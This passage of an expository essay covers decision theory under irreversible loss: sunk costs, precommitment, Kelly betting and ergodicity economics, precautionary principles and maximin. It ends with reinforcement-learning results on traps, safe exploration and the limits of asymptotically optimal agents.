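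Several studies that Doody cites found that people were more likely to honour sunk costs when they felt personally responsible for a bad initial decision. This fits his account but doesn't prove it, since, as he acknowledges, other explanations are possible. His argument also justifies honouring sunk costs only from the chooser's point of view. A manager who continues a hopeless project to protect their reputation may be acting reasonably, but the shareholders who pay for it don't benefit.

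#### Sunk costs and switching costs

Many people who seem to honour sunk costs are responding to switching costs. Suppose a company has spent 100 on a computer system that will be worth 40 to it from now on. A rival system would be worth 70, but retraining the staff would cost 50. The company should keep its current system, because switching would be worth only 20 after retraining. If retraining cost only 20, switching would be worth 50, and the company should switch. The 100 already spent makes no difference in either case. Similarly, a typist's years of practice on Qwerty are a sunk cost, while the weeks of slow typing on a new layout would be a switching cost. An observer who sees only that the typist doesn't switch can't tell which cost is the reason.

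Ignoring sunk costs can also favor continuing. Someone buys a house for 200, planning to spend 50 renovating it and then sell it. The market falls, and the house would now sell for 190 renovated or 120 as it is. Finishing brings in 190 − 50 = 140, which is 20 more than selling now. The owner may still be tempted to get out because the project as a whole will lose money either way. Doody describes experiments by Chip Heath in which people tended to abandon projects in situations like this, a reverse sunk cost effect.

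### When to bind oneself

An agent that expects to want the wrong thing later, and doubts its own resolve, can change its options in advance. The sophisticated man with the drug gets 7 by never starting. If a clinic could guarantee that he stopped in time, he would get 10 minus its fee, so the guarantee would be worth up to 3 to him. The encyclopedia describes gentler methods for someone who never manages to save for retirement. She can join a scheme that deducts money from her pay and takes a month to leave, or promise a friend that she will save. Some people use their own weakness for sunk costs by buying an expensive gym membership so that they will feel obliged to go.

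Binding oneself can also help by changing what others do. In the game of Chicken, two drivers head towards each other and the one who swerves loses. A driver who visibly throws the steering wheel out of the window forces the other to swerve. Weatherson compares honouring sunk costs to this trick, and remarks that the trick is neat when it works but becomes a very bad strategy if circumstances change slightly.

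That is the general price of early commitment: the agent can no longer act on what it learns afterwards. Suppose that leaving savings untouched until retirement is worth 10 to the saver. If no emergency occurs, there is a 50 percent chance that she will give in to temptation and spend them, which by her present standards leaves her with 4. In an emergency, having access to the money is worth 8 and having no access is worth 0. If $q$ is the probability of an emergency, locking the money away is better than leaving it free when

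$$(1-q) \times 0.5 \times 6 > 8q$$

The left side is the expected loss from temptation, and the right side is the expected loss from being unable to respond to news. Locking is better if the chance of an emergency is below about 27 percent. A third option is an account that charges a penalty of 5 for early withdrawal. Suppose the penalty is enough to stop her from spending the money on a whim, but not from withdrawing it in an emergency.

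| Probability of an emergency | Money left free | Money locked away | Penalty of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7.1 | 9.0 | 9.3 |
| 30% | 7.3 | 7.0 | 7.9 |

The penalty does best in both rows because it lets her respond to important news but not to temptation. It works only if a temptation feels less urgent than an emergency. A penalty wouldn't have stopped Odysseus, since a man who hears the Sirens' song would accept any penalty, so he needed ropes and a crew with orders to ignore him.

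The loss of information also depends on when the agent commits. An agent that binds itself years ahead cannot act on what it learns in those years, whereas one that waits until just before its preferences change gives up very little. Odysseus already had Circe's warning when his crew tied him to the mast, and he needed the ropes only until the ship was past the island.

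## Whether unrecoverable loss needs a decision rule of its own

In the sailor's decision tree, death differed from a late arrival only in having a much lower utility. Some theorists think a decision rule should recognise no other difference. Others think agents should maximise long-run growth, while others would put avoiding ruin before every other aim, or take precautions against permanent harm before anyone has proved the danger is real.

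### Counting the lost future

The argument for using expected utility here is that an unrecoverable loss is bad because of everything the agent can no longer have afterwards, and an accurate utility function already counts that.

Suppose an agent earns 1 per step for as long as it survives and has a discount factor of 0.99, so that surviving is worth 100. In one step it can earn an extra $g$ by accepting a 1 percent chance of earning nothing ever again. Accepting once is worth

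$$1 + g + 0.99 \times 0.99 \times 100 = 99.01 + g$$

so the agent should accept if $g$ is more than 0.99. If it gets the same offer at every step and always accepts, its expected total is $(1+g)/(1 - 0.99 \times 0.99)$. This is more than 100 under exactly the same condition, so repetition doesn't call for a special rule. The agent only has to count the whole future that it puts at risk each time.

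As with the breakable machine, the answer depends on the discount factor. At 0.99, the agent should accept $g = 2$ at every step, even though it will then lose everything after 100 steps on average. At 0.9999, it should accept the same risk only if $g$ is at least about 100, and this threshold rises without limit as the discount factor approaches 1.

Utilities can also make an agent very cautious about money. The economist Paul Samuelson noted in *Risk and Uncertainty* that someone at bare subsistence may refuse any option that risks a loss.

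Expected utility theory does not allow any outcome to be infinitely bad. One of its axioms, continuity, says that if someone prefers a good outcome to a middling one, and the middling one to a terrible one, they will give up the middling outcome for a gamble between the other two, provided the chance of the terrible one is small enough. People seem to accept this about their own death, since they will risk a fatal crash by driving across town to save money on shoes. It is less obvious that the axiom holds for the end of a whole society. The calculation also requires a complete list of outcomes and a probability for each, and the early sailors did not have either.

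### Maximising growth

Suppose a player repeatedly bets on a fair coin toss that either adds 50 percent to their wealth or takes away 40 percent. On average, wealth rises by 5 percent per round. But one win and one loss, in either order, turn 100 into 90, so a typical player's wealth falls by about 5 percent per round ($\sqrt{1.5 \times 0.6} \approx 0.95$).

After 100 rounds, players who started with 100 have 13,150 on average, but the median player has 0.52 and only 14 percent are ahead. A few very lucky players account for the high average. Nobody reaches zero, so the loss isn't strictly irreversible, but the median player would need 13 wins in a row to get back to 100.

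A player can do better by staking only part of their wealth in each round. In 1956 John Kelly, a researcher at Bell Labs, proposed choosing the share $f$ that maximises the average growth of the logarithm of wealth. Here that growth is

$$\tfrac12 \ln(1 + 0.5f) + \tfrac12 \ln(1 - 0.4f)$$

*A Semantic Generalization of Shannon's Information Theory and Applications* gives a general formula for the Kelly stake on a bet with two outcomes. The share of wealth to stake is the expected gain divided by the product of the possible gain and the possible loss, all measured per unit staked. If a bet is equally likely to gain 50 percent or lose 40 percent of the stake, the Kelly stake is 0.05/(0.5 × 0.4), or a quarter of the player's wealth, and typical wealth grows by about 0.6 percent per round.

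| Share staked each round | Average wealth after 100 rounds | Median wealth after 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100 | 100 |
| 25% | 346 | 186 |
| 50% | 1,181 | 100 |
| 100% | 13,150 | 0.52 |

Ziemba (2016) says in *A response to Professor Paul A. Samuelson's objections to Kelly capital growth* that the Kelly strategy maximises median wealth and minimises the time to reach large, distant goals. The strategy's drawbacks include extremely large bets when an opportunity looks very favourable in the short term.

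#### Samuelson's objection

Samuelson (2011), in *Why We Should Not Make Mean Log of Wealth Big*, first published in 1979, accepts the mathematics but rejects the advice. He grants that the Kelly player will almost certainly beat him if they play for long enough. But how often one player beats another does not measure how much each wins or loses.

In the coin game, someone with the utility function $\sqrt{c}$ from the earlier saving example should stake 50 percent of their wealth, and someone with $-1/c$, from the same example, should stake 12 percent. The Kelly stake of 25 percent is best for someone whose utility is the logarithm of wealth. These shares are the same for one round as for a thousand, so playing more rounds is no reason to switch to the Kelly stake.

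The typical fortune of a player who stakes 50 percent doesn't grow, and the Kelly player has a 69 percent chance of being ahead after 100 rounds and a 96 percent chance after 1,000. The player who stakes 50 percent accepts these odds for the small chance of a huge fortune. Ziemba, who defends Kelly's approach, grants that Samuelson was right in theory. *On the Extensive Number of Plays to Achieve Superior Performance* adds that, in practice, the "long run" in which the Kelly strategy wins can be very long for risky investments, such as many business ventures.

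Toda (2023), in *‘Ergodicity Economics’ is Pseudoscience*, sets out the same disagreement for an investor who divides money between a risky asset and a safe one. The best share to put in the risky asset is

$$\theta = \frac{\mu - r}{\gamma\sigma^2}$$

where $\mu$ is the expected return on the risky asset, $\sigma$ its volatility, $r$ the safe return and $\gamma$ the investor's relative risk aversion. Maximising growth gives the same formula with $\gamma$ fixed at 1, whatever the investor's attitude to risk.

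#### The argument from ergodicity

The physicist Ole Peters thinks the mistake lies in using averages over possible outcomes. In *The Ergodicity Problem in Economics* (2019), he calls a quantity ergodic if its average over time equals its average over all possible outcomes. Wealth in the coin game isn't ergodic. The average of 13,150 describes what members of a large group could each have if they pooled their winnings, but a single player gets only one sequence of tosses and can't pool winnings across the other possible sequences.

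Peters therefore proposes maximising a growth rate that is ergodic:

$$g = \frac{\Delta v(x)}{\Delta t}$$

where $x$ is wealth. If gains and losses are fixed amounts, $v(x) = x$. If they are proportions of wealth, as in the coin game, $v(x) = \ln x$. Peters and Murray Gell-Mann explain in *Evaluating gambles using dynamics* (2014) that, in the second case, a player's growth rate converges to its expected value with probability one. On this view, the same person should look bold in one environment and cautious in the other, without any change in personality.

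Doctor, Wakker and Wang (2020), in *Economists’ views on the ergodicity problem*, reply that expected utility needs no assumption about ergodicity. Its standard justifications concern one person making one choice, and nobody has to receive the average. They also give a counterexample in which someone with $10,000 faces three rounds of one of two processes:

- In process A, wealth shrinks to a thousandth in every round, for certain.
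- In process B, wealth grows tenfold in each round with a probability of 99.99 percent. Otherwise it shrinks by a factor of 1 followed by 200,000 zeros.

Process A leaves less than a cent, while Process B leaves $10 million with a probability of over 99.9 percent. A still has the higher average growth rate, because B's tiny chance of near-total loss outweighs its other outcomes in the average.

The disaster in B may not happen in three rounds, though Peters could correctly answer that it is bound to happen in a long enough game. Under the growth rule, a Kelly player refuses any chance of losing everything, however small the chance and however large the prize, because the logarithm of wealth falls without limit as wealth approaches zero.

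The criticism of Peters's account of expected utility seems right. His argument explains why the average is a bad guide to what a typical player will experience, but it doesn't show that everyone should care only about the typical result. Doctor and colleagues also point out that people want to spend money along the way, and that some outcomes aren't quantities and so have no growth rate. The death of a sailor or the loss of a species, for example, is hard to describe in terms of growth.

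#### Do people adapt to how wealth changes?

In *Ergodicity-breaking reveals time optimal decision making in humans* (2021), Meder, Rabe and colleagues tested Peters's prediction on 18 people in Copenhagen. Each person came on two days and started both with 1,000 Danish kroner, about $155. They first watched how nine images changed their wealth. On one day, each image added or subtracted a fixed amount of up to 428 kroner. On the other, it multiplied their wealth by a fixed factor, from about a half to about two.

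The participants then lay in a brain scanner and made 312 choices a day between two gambles. Each gamble was a fair coin toss between two of the images. Participants didn't see the results, but at the end of each day the experimenters picked ten of the chosen gambles at random and applied the outcomes to the participants' money.

Meder and colleagues fitted the utility function

$$u(x) = \frac{x^{1-\eta} - 1}{1-\eta}$$

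which is linear for $\eta = 0$ and becomes logarithmic as $\eta$ approaches 1. Peters's theory predicts a value of 0 on the additive day and 1 on the multiplicative day, while a stable utility function would have the same value on both. The estimate rose for all 18 people, by 1.001 on average. The most likely values across the group were 0.15 and 1.15.

The evidence is less clear for the choices that best separate the theories. Linear and logarithmic utility ranked the gambles differently in only 25 of the 312 choices. In those 25, participants took the gamble with the higher expected logarithmic utility 72 percent of the time on the multiplicative day, as predicted. On the additive day they took it 49 percent of the time, although someone with linear utility would have preferred the other gamble.

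Doctor and colleagues, who commented on an early version, object that the analysis treats each choice as if its result were the final payment. They add that changes that multiply wealth are harder to judge than changes that add to it, so a dislike of unclear odds could explain the extra caution.

A preregistered replication by Skjold, Steinkamp and colleagues (2026), *Ergodicity transformations predict human decision-making under risk*, answers some of these concerns. Its 58 participants saw their wealth on the screen throughout, and every gamble took effect at once. All 58 were more risk-averse when wealth changes were multiplicative, and the most likely group values for risk aversion were 0.10 with additive changes and 1.06 with multiplicative ones. The replication isn't independent, since Peters and Oliver Hulme, who led the first experiment, are among its authors, and it still analyses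 each choice separately. Skjold and colleagues report that Vanhoyweghen, Verbeken and colleagues (2022), in *The influence of ergodicity on risk affinity of timed and non-timed respondents*, found the same shift only when people had to decide quickly.

These experiments are fairly good evidence that people become more cautious when gambles multiply their wealth, but no experiment of this kind can settle whether they ought to use logarithmic utility.

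### Absolute priority for avoiding ruin

In *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)* (2014), Taleb, Read and colleagues argue that no benefit can justify a real risk of ruin. They limit this rule to harm that is permanent and spreads through a whole system, such as the extinction of humanity, so individuals may still risk everything they own. Taleb and colleagues think genetically modified crops carry a risk of ruin, while the harm from nuclear energy is comparatively limited.

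Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A society that takes a small risk of ruin, survives, and keeps taking it will eventually be ruined.
2. Ruin lasts forever, so the harm is infinite.
3. Any probability above zero, multiplied by infinite harm, is still infinite, while all possible gains are finite.
4. So society should refuse any action with a real risk of ruin, and those who propose a suspect action must show with near certainty that it is safe.

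The first premise holds if the hazard stays the same, as the arithmetic of survival showed. But it doesn't make a single exposure as bad as ruin. Someone who takes a 1 in 10,000 risk once has a 9,999 in 10,000 chance of surviving it. Taleb and colleagues are right that a reason to take the risk once is usually a reason to take it again. An agent that considers its whole future at each choice already accounts for this, as the earlier example showed.

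The second premise assumes that society would otherwise have lasted forever. But every option, including doing nothing, carries some risk of ruin from asteroids, volcanoes and pandemics. If this background risk is 1 in 10,000 per year, society will last another 10,000 years on average. An additional one-off risk of 1 in 10,000 then shortens that expected future by one year. This is a large loss, but some benefits could justify it. The expected future would be infinite if society had some chance of surviving forever, which is possible only if the yearly risks add up to a finite total.

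Under the third premise, the rule cannot be used to compare risks. If ruin is infinitely bad, a one-in-two chance of it is as bad as a one-in-a-trillion chance. Since every option carries some risk of ruin, all options are equally bad.

A defender can repair this by ranking options by their probability of ruin first and using other benefits only to break ties. (Some planning methods similarly compare the chance of reaching a goal before they compare cost.) But then a tiny difference in the probability of ruin outweighs any other benefit. Suppose a vaccine would save a million lives, and somebody estimates that it adds one in a trillion to the risk of ruin. The rule forbids the vaccine. If somebody else estimates that leaving people unvaccinated adds two in a trillion, the rule requires it. The million lives don't affect the decision in either case, and nobody can estimate such probabilities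 accurately enough to know which is higher.

Taleb and colleagues avoid some of these results by treating certain risks as practically zero. They argue that the earth has survived trillions of natural variations over three billion years. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because nobody would be here to consider the question if the earth hadn't survived. Small risks can also add up under a cut-off. If society ignores all risks below one in a billion, a billion independent actions just under the limit together have a 63 percent chance of causing ruin. Society could cap the total risk instead, but it would then have to weigh the benefits of different actions to decide which to allow under the cap.

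Two of their points still hold despite these objections. Losing everything is more than ten times as bad as losing a tenth, because a society that loses a tenth can recover. Waiting for clear evidence of a danger is also a bad policy if the first such evidence is the disaster itself. Expected utility can account for both points, though analysts who extrapolate from past losses may not.

### Precautionary principles

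Most precautionary principles don't give absolute priority to preventing irreversible harm. Under the 1992 Rio Declaration, "lack of full scientific certainty" is no reason to postpone "cost-effective measures" against environmental damage when there are "threats of serious or irreversible damage". The declaration doesn't specify how much to spend, and its requirement that measures be cost-effective lets governments weigh costs against benefits.

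The Wingspread statement, a stronger version of the precautionary principle that environmentalists drew up at a 1998 conference, puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes an activity. In 2002 the legal scholar Richard Stewart sorted the principle's many formulations into four groups. The mildest says only that uncertainty shouldn't automatically prevent regulation. Another requires a safety margin, a third requires the best available technology, and the strictest bans an activity until its proponents show that it carries no appreciable risk.

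#### Sunstein's two principles

Under Sunstein's principle for irreversible harm, regulators should pay to keep their options open. The principle applies the idea behind quasi-option value and is compatible with expected utility.

*Irreversible and Catastrophic* bases its principle for catastrophic harm on three considerations. People sometimes fail to appreciate the expected value of catastrophic losses. Politicians may delay precautions without good reason when they cost money now and the benefits come much later. And regulators sometimes face uncertainty rather than risk, meaning they can't assign probabilities to the outcomes.

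The first two considerations are about correcting mistakes, so an expected-utility maximiser could accept them as advice for governments that miscalculate or delay. Only uncertainty in this strict sense gives a reason to use a different rule. Sunstein also warns that eliminating the worst case sometimes causes far more serious problems than it solves.

#### Maximin and its conditions

Maximin is the rule of choosing the option whose worst possible outcome is best, without using probabilities. In 1975 the economist John Harsanyi objected with the example of a New Yorker who is offered a dull, badly paid job in New York and an excellent one in Chicago. Taking the Chicago job means flying there, and the plane might crash. Someone following maximin would therefore take the dull job, which seems absurd.

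The philosopher Stephen Gardiner replied in 2006 that maximin is reasonable only under certain conditions, which he took mostly from John Rawls:

- The decision-makers have no reliable probabilities.
- They care little about what they could gain beyond the amount that maximin guarantees.
- The options that maximin rejects could have unacceptable outcomes.
- The outcomes under consideration are realistic.

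Harsanyi's example fails the first two conditions, since statistics on plane crashes are good and the better job matters a great deal.

When all four conditions hold, expected utility usually gives the same answer. Suppose a safe option is worth 9, while a risky one is worth 10 if all goes well and −1,000 if it ends in disaster. The safe option has the higher expected utility if the chance of disaster is above about 1 in 1,000. A decision-maker doesn't need to know the exact probability to choose the safe option, only to have good reason to think it is above that threshold.

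The choice is harder when the evidence gives only a range of probabilities that extends above and below that figure. Manski (2026) criticises policy analysts for making exact predictions that their data can't support, and recommends reporting ranges, in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined*. Suppose the chance of disaster lies between 0.01 and 0.15 percent. The risky option is then worth between 8.5 and 9.9. A cautious rule that maximises the lowest expected value selects the safe option, which is worth 9. A rule that minimises the largest possible regret selects the risky option, because it is at worst about 0.5 below the safe one, whereas the safe option could be 0.9 below the risky one. So people who agree that they don't know the probability can still disagree about what to do.

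#### Does precaution forbid every option?

Sunstein's best-known criticism is that strong precautionary principles are paralysing. If a government must avoid every action that might do serious harm, it cannot approve a genetically modified crop, because the crop might damage ecosystems, and it cannot ban the crop, because a ban might leave people hungry. *Irreversible and Catastrophic* stresses that regulation can itself cause irreversible harm.

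*Reconstructing Precaution, Deconstructing Misconceptions* (2007) replies that this criticism misunderstands a reasonable version of the precautionary principle. Under that version, decisions should err on the side of preserving the environment when there is uncertainty and a risk of irreversible harm. Decision-makers should also proceed in steps, learn as they go, and consider both expert assessments and people's values. Precaution in this sense encourages research into new technologies and doesn't halt them.

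This answers the charge of paralysis in cases where one option clearly preserves more than the other. It doesn't help with the road that loggers needed to remove diseased trees, since either building the road or leaving it unbuilt could permanently damage the forest. The advice to learn first can also conflict with the advice to preserve, because sometimes only a trial can reveal the harm.

Another reply is to limit the principle to a narrow class of dangers, as Taleb and colleagues do and as Gardiner does in a different way. If only realistic threats of global ruin count, then in most decisions at most one option will carry such a threat. The charge of paralysis therefore succeeds against principles that apply to any possible serious harm, but not against these narrower ones. When both options carry a realistic threat of ruin, though, even a narrow principle needs a way to compare them.

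### Where the rules agree and where they differ

In ordinary cases, the choice of decision rule rarely changes what an agent should do. Under all of the rules, a sailor with a 5 percent chance of death and a supply of wax should use the wax. An agent should also keep the option to reverse a choice when doing so requires giving up almost nothing.

The rules give different answers in less ordinary cases. In the table, the growth rule is Kelly's, priority for ruin is the version that ranks options first by their probability of ruin, and maximin is applied without Gardiner's conditions.

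| Case | Expected utility | Growth rule | Priority for ruin | Maximin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A known risk of ruin of one in a billion, with a large benefit | Accept if the benefit is large enough | Refuse | Refuse, unless the risk counts as zero | Refuse |
| Staking everything on the 50/40 coin toss, 100 times | Depends on the utility function | Refuse, but stake a quarter | No objection, since nobody reaches zero | Refuse |
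| A risk of ruin of unknown size | Needs an estimate | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |
| A 1 percent risk of ruin, or a 2 percent risk with larger benefits | Weigh the risk against the benefits | Cannot rank them | Take the 1 percent | A tie |

Expected utility has a clear advantage when all options carry some risk of ruin, because it can weigh a small difference in risk against a large difference in benefits. The growth rule and maximin can't rank the options, and priority for ruin ignores the benefits.

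Expected utility is harder to defend when the chance of disaster is unknown. In the example with payoffs of 9, 10 and −1,000, someone who guesses that chance to be 1 in 500 should choose the safe option, while someone who guesses 1 in 5,000 should choose the risky one. For an event that has never happened, the evidence may not favour either guess. Maximin doesn't require a guess, but anyone using it still has to decide which worst cases are realistic, which is a rough judgement of probability.

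## Why learning by trial fails when some mistakes are permanent

An agent that can't assign probabilities to outcomes can learn them by trial and error if it can make up for each mistake later. If some mistakes are permanent, there are very simple environments in which no learner can be sure of doing well.

### Two environments that look the same

*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) describes an agent with two actions, $a$ and $b$. As long as it takes $a$, it earns 1 per step. If it ever takes $b$, it moves to a second state and earns 0 forever, whatever it does there. In another environment, the two actions are swapped. The agent doesn't know which environment it is in.

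Before its first action, the agent has seen nothing that could tell the environments apart. It therefore picks $a$ with the same probability $q$ in both. Over $n$ steps,

$$\text{Regret}_1 \ge (1-q)\,n, \qquad \text{Regret}_2 \ge q\,n$$

The agent's expected regrets in the two environments add up to at least $n$, so at least one of them is $n/2$ or more, and the agent cannot have sublinear regret in both. The first step shows the agent which action was right, but if it chose wrongly, it can no longer use that information.

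Marcus Hutter used a similar pair in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* (2000). The first action leads either to "heaven", with a reward of 1 forever, or to "hell", with a reward of 0 forever. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) call this the "Heaven or Hell" problem in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*. Osband and Van Roy (2016) note in *Posterior Sampling for Reinforcement Learning Without Episodes* that even if the agent knows everything about the problem except which action is which, its expected regret is at least $n/2$ when both possibilities are equally likely.

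Caution doesn't help either. Suppose the agent has a safe action that gives a reward of 0.5 per step and one untried action that leads to heaven or hell. If it tries the untried action after $t$ steps, it loses $0.5t$ if the action leads to heaven and $0.5(n-t)$ if it leads to hell. These two losses add up to $n/2$ for any $t$. An agent that never tries the action loses $n/2$ if it would have led to heaven.

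A planner can also fail to tell two environments apart because of how it models them. Some planners use a learned model that predicts only the average result of an action. *Contingency Planning with Latent World Models under Irreversible Outcomes* (2026) proves that any such planner loses time in at least one of two environments with the same averages. Both environments have a short crossing and a longer detour to the goal, but in one of them the crossing sometimes leaves the agent stuck. Suppose the crossing takes 20 steps, the detour takes 24, and the risky crossing has a 10 percent chance of trapping the agent, which then uses all 100 steps of its attempt. The detour wastes 4 steps if the crossing is safe, but the risky crossing takes 0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × 100 = 28 steps on average, 4 more than the detour. This failure is easier to fix than Kosoy's, because a planner that keeps the possible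 results separate can choose correctly in both environments.

### What counts as a trap

Kosoy defines a trap as a state that, once the agent reaches it, forces its regret to grow in proportion to time. To make this exact, let $V^0(s)$ be the best average reward that an extremely patient agent can expect from state $s$:

$$V^0(s) = \lim_{\gamma \to 1}\;(1-\gamma)\,\max_\pi \mathbb{E}\sum_{t \ge 0} \gamma^t R(s_t)$$

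An action risks a trap if the expected $V^0$ of the next state is lower than that of the current state. For the breakable machine, $V^0$ is 1 while it works and 0 once it is broken. Running it fast for one step lowers the expected $V^0$ to 0.9, so it risks a trap. The extra reward from that step has no effect on the long-run average.

If the owner can repair the machine for 50, though, the broken machine isn't a trap, because a single cost of 50 also disappears in the average. By this definition, no finite loss is a trap, even one that would ruin an owner with a shorter horizon. But an agent that could have had 1 per step forever and now gets 0.9 forever is in a trap, even though its reward is still fairly good.

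### Assuming the problem away

Most guarantees for learning agents avoid the two-environment argument in one of three ways.

In episodic learning, the environment resets to a starting state after a set number of steps. With a reset every 10 steps, an agent that first picks the road to hell loses 10 and then avoids that road, so its total regret is 10 however long it continues. Resets are realistic for a video game or a simulator. But as Kosoy points out, this approach treats many fatal mistakes during training as acceptable, which they aren't for a spacecraft or a surgical patient. Training in a simulator helps only if the simulator includes the danger, and Plaut and colleagues argue that sufficiently general agents will inevitably meet new situations after deployment.

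Marin Moreno, Brégère and Gaillard (2026) also consider resets often unrealistic. In the framework of *Online Markov Decision Processes with Terminal Law Constraints*, the agents must return to their initial distribution over states themselves after a fixed number of steps. This removes the need for an outside reset, but a way back must still exist.

**Reachability.** A second approach is to assume that mistakes can't cut the agent off from any state. In a communicating MDP, some policy leads from any state to any other. In an ergodic MDP, as Osband and Van Roy define it, every policy eventually does, which is a stronger condition. (Other authors use "ergodic" for the weaker one.) Heaven or Hell satisfies neither condition.

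Even when the assumption is true, the way back may be very long. The diameter $D$ of an MDP is the expected time it takes to get between the two states that are furthest apart, using the best route. According to Leike, Lattimore and colleagues (2016), in *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments*, the worst-case regret of any learner is at least of the order of

$$\sqrt{D\,S\,A\,n}$$

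where $S$ and $A$ are the numbers of states and actions. If a machine has two states and two actions, and repairing it takes 10,000 steps, this expression is larger than $n$ until $n$ reaches 40,000. A guarantee of that size is therefore worthless to an owner who plans to use the machine for 20,000 steps, although nothing in the problem is strictly irreversible.

To recover from a mistake, an agent only needs to regain equally good rewards, even if it can't return to the same state. In *On the Possibility of Learning in Reactive Environments with Arbitrary Dependence*, Ryabko and Hutter (2008) call an environment recoverable if the best long-run average reward is still achievable after any finite series of actions. They show that recoverability is not quite enough for an agent to learn to reach that average. If a mistake at step $k$ loses all rewards for the next $k$ steps, the agent can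 always recover, but each new experiment halves its average. If the mistake loses only $\sqrt{k}$ steps of rewards, an experiment at step 10,000 lowers the average by about 1 percent. Ryabko and Hutter prove that, roughly speaking, a learner can reach the best average in every environment on a countable list if the reward lost during recovery grows more slowly than the time already elapsed.

*Near Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in Non-Communicating Markov Decision Processes* (2018) relaxes the assumption differently. The designer may list states that the agent can never reach, and the agent doesn't need to know which states those are. But the agent must still start in a part of the environment where it can get from any state to any other.

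**Forgiving measures of regret.** The remaining approach compares the agent with the best it could do from where it is now, not with the best it could have done from the start. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, call a policy $\pi$ strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every environment $\mu$ of some class,

$$V^*_\mu(h_{<t}) - V^\pi_\mu(h_{<t}) \to 0$$

Here $h_{<t}$ is everything that has happened to the agent before step $t$, $V^*_\mu$ is the best value it could still achieve, and $V^\pi_\mu$ is the value its own policy will achieve. A policy is weakly asymptotically optimal if the average gap between these two values goes to zero, so it may keep making serious mistakes as long as they become rare.

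Both definitions take the agent's own history as given. In hell every action earns 0, so the best achievable value is 0, and so is the gap between it and the agent's value. An agent that goes to hell on its first step therefore counts as optimal from then on. Lattimore and Hutter acknowledge this and think the problem is probably unavoidable in environments with traps.

Hutter's *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* argues that it is fairer to count an agent's errors than its lost rewards. The agent in Heaven or Hell made one wrong decision with too little information, so that should count as one error rather than a lifetime of lost rewards. This is reasonable if the aim is to judge how well the agent reasons. It doesn't help someone decide whether to let the agent fly a spacecraft, because that person cares about what happens to the spacecraft.

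### Why an agent that must become optimal tries everything

Asymptotic optimality is a much weaker demand than sublinear regret, since past mistakes don't count against the agent. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) prove in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* that an agent still can't meet this demand safely, at least if it must become optimal in every computable environment, meaning every environment whose probabilities a computer program could calculate.

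In the theorem, an event is accessible infinitely often if the agent gets infinitely many recognisable opportunities to follow some plan of fixed length that would bring the event about with at least some fixed probability $\varepsilon$. Otherwise the event becomes inaccessible.

The proof also needs a "No Heaven" assumption. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the agent's value in the true environment must not approach 1. This means the agent never reaches a position where it can expect nearly maximal rewards from then on.

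Under this assumption, if the agent is strongly asymptotically optimal, every event either happens or becomes inaccessible, with probability 1. This includes the agent's own destruction. The proof runs roughly as follows:

1. Suppose the agent keeps getting opportunities to carry out some plan, but does so only five times, say, and never again.
2. There is another computable environment that behaves exactly like the true one until the sixth attempt, and then pays the maximum reward forever.
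3. The agent never makes that attempt, so it has the same experiences and acts in the same way in both environments. By the No Heaven assumption, its value stays below 1 in both.
4. In the second environment, however, a sixth attempt would be worth nearly 1 at every opportunity. The gap never closes, so the agent isn't asymptotically optimal there, which contradicts the guarantee.
5. The agent must therefore carry out every such plan infinitely often. If each attempt has a probability of at least $\varepsilon$ of destroying it, its chance of surviving $m$ separate attempts is at most $(1-\varepsilon)^m$, which goes to zero.

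The agent can't avoid a permanent mistake just by exploring less and less often. If it explores with probability $1/t$ at step $t$, it still explores infinitely often, because these probabilities add up to infinity, as did the hazards of 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on that made eventual loss certain.

At least one agent can meet the guarantee, so the result is not vacuous. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2019) constructs a randomising agent that is more likely to explore when it expects to learn more. This agent meets the guarantee provided it doesn't become more and more farsighted. Lattimore and Hutter had already shown that no deterministic policy can meet it for any computable discount function. A similar theorem covers weakly optimal agents, but it defines accessibility more narrowly, requiring the opportunities to make up a positive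 share of all steps.

Such an agent may escape destruction if destruction becomes inaccessible, which Cohen and colleagues call incapacitation. They compare it to a mental hospital that takes away patients' pens because patients could hurt themselves with them. That seems too gloomy as a general description, since fencing off the only cliff in a park also makes falling inaccessible, but visitors lose little. The theorem also sets no time limit, so the fatal experiment could come after a million years. And it applies only to agents guaranteed to be asymptotically optimal. One of the three researchers wondered as a child whether he could fly by jumping from high enough, but he never tested it, so he lacked that guarantee.

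### Leaving it to the prior

A Bayesian would say that the agent should start with a prior, meaning initial probabilities for the environments it might be in, and maximise expected value rather than seek such a guarantee.

A Bayesian agent can still choose an action in Kosoy's example, even though no policy there guarantees low regret. Suppose the agent thinks there is a 90 percent chance that $a$ is the good action. It takes $a$ and expects to lose $0.1n$ over $n$ steps. This expected regret is still linear, but by the agent's own estimate no policy does better. The prior can also make the agent cautious. If a third action always paid 0.6 per step, an agent with 50:50 beliefs would choose that one.

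An agent cannot test its prior before making an irreversible choice. Suppose one agent is 70 percent sure that $a$ is good and another is 70 percent sure that $b$ is. If both could try each action many times without lasting harm, their beliefs would converge and their priors would hardly matter. Here they take opposite actions on the first step. Afterward they agree about which action was good, but the agent that chose the other action is in hell and cannot leave.

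#### The dogmatic prior

Hutter's theoretical agent AIXI uses a general prior that covers every computable environment and gives more weight to those that a shorter program can describe. These weights depend on the programming language. This matters little for predicting a sequence, because changing the language changes the number of errors by at most a constant. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, show that no similar guarantee holds for an agent that acts.

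They start with any computable policy $\pi$, however foolish, and an ordinary mixture $\xi$ of all computable environments. They then define an environment $\nu$ that behaves just like $\xi$ as long as the agent follows $\pi$, but pays 0 forever as soon as it does anything else. The new prior is

$$\xi' = \tfrac12\,\nu + \tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\xi$$

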